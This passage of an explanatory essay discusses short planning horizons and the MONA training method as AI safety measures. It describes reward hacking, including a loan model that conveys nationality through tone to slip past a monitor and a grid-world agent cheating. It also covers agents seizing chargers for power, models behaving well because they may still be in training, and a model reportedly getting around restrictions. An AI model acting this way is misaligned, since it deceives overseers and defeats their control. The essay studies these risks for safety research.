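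The 100-step planner overtakes the capped one at about 330,000 samples. But a team that can raise its cap a few steps at a time can benefit from doing so as soon as it passes 10,900 samples, so the pressure to loosen the cap builds gradually.

These are only upper bounds, and the actual loss depends on the task. In the charger example, a robot limited to a discount factor of γ = 0.8 loses nearly half of its possible score.

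A cap that suits the model's accuracy may also be too loose for safety. If each step is an hour, taking over the chargers becomes worthwhile at an effective horizon of 7.7 steps, so a 5-step cap would prevent it but a 10-step cap wouldn't. At 10,900 samples, tightening the cap to 5 steps raises the ceiling only from 95 to 96.3. At 1.09 million samples, the ceiling is 95.1 with the 5-step cap and 50 without a cap.

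How the designers impose the cap also matters. At γ = 0.8, the robot would still spend five hours taking the chargers if this more than tripled its deliveries. A hard cutoff after five hours gives every later reward a weight of zero, so the robot would not take the chargers however many deliveries it would gain afterward.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar and colleagues offer a reason for short horizons that doesn't depend on bad forecasts. They worry about reward hacking, which they distinguish from the overfitting that Jiang and colleagues studied. In reward hacking, an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. An agent with a perfect world model can still exploit a badly specified reward, and better forecasts may help it find more elaborate ways to do so. This case for a short horizon therefore gets stronger as models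 improve.

Their method is called MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Where ordinary reinforcement learning counts all the later rewards, MONA scores an action by

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's later prospects. In practice, the training software cuts each recorded run into single steps and adds the approval to each step's reward. Whatever the agent goes on to earn has no effect on the score of an earlier action.

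Suppose a dispatcher rates a delivery robot's moves. Handing over a parcel earns 1 and needs no approval. Driving to a charger when its battery is low earns nothing immediately, but the dispatcher understands why it's useful and gives it 2. Blocking a rival's charger also earns nothing immediately, and the dispatcher gives it 0 because they can't see why a delivery robot would do that. The robot learns to recharge and to leave the rival alone, even if its model correctly predicts that holding every charger would double its deliveries. The foresight in its behavior comes from the dispatcher's judgment about which moves will be useful later.

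The method can also use a horizon of several steps, with a hard cutoff and the approval added at the end. The cutoff still can't rule out a long scheme whose early steps happen to earn reward. If many customers live beside chargers, the robot might end up parked at most of the chargers while making ordinary deliveries and need only another hour to take the rest. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this but consider such accidents much less dangerous than an agent trained to look for long schemes.

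### What the experiments found

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in the programming task and camera grid world described earlier, and in a third setting where a language model summarised loan applications and then decided whether to lend based only on its summary. They generated the loan data so that an applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the summary.

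A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The agent trained with MONA scored about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher, although the monitor penalised almost nothing. This agent had learned to describe the same finances in a more negative tone for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and the tone then influenced its decision. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's hardly changed.

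Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took exact figures for the camera grid world from data the original team released. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues also started an agent from a policy that always cheated, and training with MONA stopped the cheating. The method must therefore do more than keep agents from discovering how to cheat.

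Cheating in the grid world became more common with longer horizons. If the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera rather than one, it could have a longer horizon without cheating. In both this example and the charger example, a horizon is safe only if it is short compared with the time a harmful scheme takes, and designers usually won't know that time in advance.

David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, discussed a weakness of the programming experiment in an interview with Filan (2025). The model received a reward for writing correct tests, and easy tests can be just as correct as thorough ones. Lindner thought the short-sighted model still wrote thorough tests because the language model grading them probably favoured thoroughness a little, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. His team hadn't tried a grader that rewarded correctness alone. MONA removes the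 later reward for setting up a cheat but doesn't punish the set-up, so it relies on honest steps looking at least slightly better to the overseer.

### What the overseer can recognise

A MONA agent's performance depends on the approval it receives. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent does at least as well as an expert if approval equals the total reward that the expert would go on to collect after each action. Lindner expects MONA agents to do much better than people at some work, because people can often recognise a good research proposal that they would never have thought of.

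An agent trained this way would still miss good ideas that no overseer can recognise. The researchers cite a move that the Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which baffled top players and later turned out to be brilliant. Filan isn't sure it is a good example, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He proposed training a Go program on the judgement of a strong amateur and measuring how far it surpassed the amateur, which would show how much this kind of oversight limits performance in at least one game.

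Overseers could try to recover some of the performance lost to short horizons by basing approval on observed outcomes, but this can bring the cheating back. In one version of the loan task, the researchers passed each summary to a separate model that was no longer being trained, and approved the summary if that model made the right decision. The agent soon went back to conveying nationality through tone, because the other model responded to it. At the extreme, an overseer could let the agent finish the whole task and use the final score as approval, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

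Approval based purely on prediction can fail too. Filan raised an objection from the AI researcher Richard Ngo with Lindner, in which an AI writes a novel one paragraph at a time. The overseer reads the first paragraph, correctly predicts that the book will sell, and approves, without realising that it will sell because it is persuasive propaganda for AI. The danger is greatest when the overseer can foresee the good result but not the bad way it comes about. Lindner agreed that this could happen, particularly if approval came from a prediction market, but he found it hard to think of realistic cases in which a person would make the mistake. Better world models might create such cases, because an overseer could rely on an accurate forecast without understanding the reasons behind it.

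Little evidence exists so far about imperfect overseers. In the grid world, the 99.9% result came from using approval calculated from a policy that already did the task correctly, which nobody would have for a new task. Heath replaced this with approval from a simple model trained on examples of good and bad behaviour. The best resulting agent never cheated, but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most versions only once. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat, so the experiment can't show whether learned approval is safe. Lindner said in 2025 that his team had hoped to demonstrate MONA in realistic settings but hadn't managed to.

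### Whether short-sighted training makes a short-sighted agent

MONA determines what training rewards, but an agent may come to care about something else. *Open Problems with Myopia* aims for an agent whose own reasoning has a discount factor of 0, which the essay calls time-limited myopia. The standard example is an agent that imitates a human one step at a time. A far-sighted imitator might give people an unusually simple plan now so that they would be easier to imitate when they carried it out. A time-limited imitator has no reason to do this because it gives no weight to its later success.

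The essay warns that short-sighted training may not produce such reasoning, and concedes that nobody has defined it precisely. Even an agent that cares only about the present can act as if it cared about the future. Take the button described earlier, which earns 1 point now and loses 10 in the next episode. Suppose the agent believes that an identical agent played the previous episode and reasoned as it does. If it presses, the other agent must have pressed too, and it ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, it ends up with 0. It therefore refrains, even though short-sightedness should have prevented such patient behaviour.

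Uncertainty about the time can have the same effect. Suppose pressing the button takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000, and the agent doesn't know which step it is at. If it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that step 1,000 has passed, it expects to lose more than the 1 point it gains. Similarly, an AI that can't tell whether it is still in training might behave well for the sake of its deployment, which may already have begun as far as it knows.

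Both lines of reasoning require an agent that understands its own situation well. A better world model could therefore weaken even this kind of myopia, which does not depend on poor forecasts of the distant future. The essay suggests building agents that always believe they know who they are and never cooperate with their copies. One reader felt "a sense of doom" about relying on AIs to stay dumb in certain ways while becoming more capable in others.

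A later, more reassuring comment on the essay argues that the usual training methods reward individual actions, so an agent that seeks reward would learn to press the button if its training included enough games like this one. Cooperation between copies becomes more likely if developers also select among whole agents, as the delivery firm does when it copies the software of its best robots.

### Whether short-horizon systems can do long-horizon work

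In his report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith expects strong pressure to give AIs long-term aims, because people want help with things like a company's profits next year. Even safety training can encourage such aims. A developer wants a chatbot to refuse to help with a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for ten years, so the training is meant to make the chatbot avoid contributing to harm that would happen long after the conversation ends.

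But Carlsmith thinks AIs without long-term aims could do much of the research needed to make AI safe. An AI could write papers, run short experiments, look for bugs or test a system's security, and people could judge each result fairly quickly.

Short-horizon AIs might help with projects that last for years. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. The AI cares only about the reward for each step it suggests, and it isn't powerful enough to take control of the reward. If the person can recognise good steps without being able to invent them, the AI gets the most reward by suggesting steps that lead to the money. If it can instead talk the person into rewarding bad plans, Carlsmith expects it to suggest plans that look good but fail, rather than plans for a takeover.

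Carlsmith gives four reasons to remain pessimistic. Some necessary tasks may be too hard for people to check. Developers may be unable to control which goals an AI ends up with. A powerful short-horizon AI may be fairly easy to turn into a dangerous long-horizon one. Developers who train long-horizon AIs directly may get better results. He thinks people may well train such AIs, whether or not safety research needs them.

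How much better those results would be depends on how often the intermediate steps of a good long plan look bad or pointless. Under the 10-step cap in the table, an agent ignores all later rewards. A MONA agent can still pursue those rewards if its overseer sees how each step helps, so it misses only the plans whose value the overseer can't see. If Barak and Edelman are right that strategies too complicated for people to follow rarely work outside games, those plans are few and short horizons reduce performance only slightly. The loss could be much larger in mathematics or chip design, where people can check the final result but may not follow how it was reached.

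Oversight also costs money. A firm that trains a programming agent on week-long projects can run automatic tests at the end. If it instead rates each hour of a 40-hour project, it has to pay someone to make 40 judgements or build a model that can make them. Lindner told Filan that producing approval would probably cost more than MONA saves in computing. A firm may therefore choose longer training tasks just because final results are cheaper to score.

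### Longer tasks in practice

Developers who train a chatbot on ratings of single replies are already doing something close to MONA, as Lindner pointed out. With agents that work alone for long periods, developers now have to decide, for example, whether to let the agent work for a day and score the result, or stop it after an hour and ask whether its approach is sensible. Lindner recommends the longest step in which the model can't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't undo. More capable models can do more in an hour, so this limit should get shorter as models improve, unless oversight improves too.

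Developers are moving towards longer tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model trained to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, which shows why a developer would want such a system. During limited internal use, however, it kept trying when it ran into restrictions that had stopped earlier models, and it sometimes found ways around them.

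OpenAI paused access to the model. It then trained the model to retain its instructions better over long runs and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions, because a sequence can have a result nobody would approve even when each action looks acceptable. After testing these changes, OpenAI restored limited access, choosing to supervise long runs more closely rather than give them up.

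In the incidents OpenAI describes, the model seems to have been trying to finish its assigned tasks, so the incidents aren't evidence that it had goals of its own. The post also doesn't state how long the training episodes were, and a model that can work for weeks may have trained on much shorter tasks.

Rohin Shah, who also worked on MONA, told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that developers might accidentally train AIs to be deceptive. But he expected reinforcement learning to cover "a week or a month at most", rather than a year. Training would then directly reward an agent for looking ahead only that far, which is still a long time. If every hour of a 168-hour week counts equally and taking control doubles the delivery robot's deliveries for the rest of the week, the robot gains as long as taking control takes less than three and a half days. Carlsmith also expects long training tasks to make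 it more likely that an AI acquires goals that extend beyond the task.

### What a designer should state

A claim that an agent "plans only ten steps ahead" is of little use for safety without the reason.

| Why the agent is short-sighted | Effect of a more accurate model | What the designer should state |
|---|---|---|
| Its objective gives later results no weight | Its objective stays short, but it may find faster ways to gain power | What the reward measures, how long an episode lasts, and whether later results affect training |
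| A fixed cap restrains an agent with a longer objective | The cap costs more performance | How much performance the cap gives up, who can lift it, and whether it also limits the value function |
| Its forecasts are too poor for longer plans | It plans further ahead | How the designers choose the horizon, and at what horizon harmful plans become worthwhile |

Designers who claim their agent has a short objective also need to say what happens after an episode ends, because retraining on faults found weeks later lengthens the objective, as in Christiano's example. They should give evidence of how the agent behaves, since training on a short-sighted reward may not have produced a short-sighted agent.

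If an agent works in a simulator, its designers can test whether an inaccurate world model keeps its horizon short. They can replace the learned model with the simulator, choose the horizon by their usual method, and see whether it gets longer. If it does, they should expect the horizon to lengthen as the learned model improves. Language-model agents usually have no separate world model to replace. For these agents, the designers could supply reliable information about the later effects of each option, leave the instructions and rewards unchanged, and check whether the agent begins to give up immediate gains for later ones.
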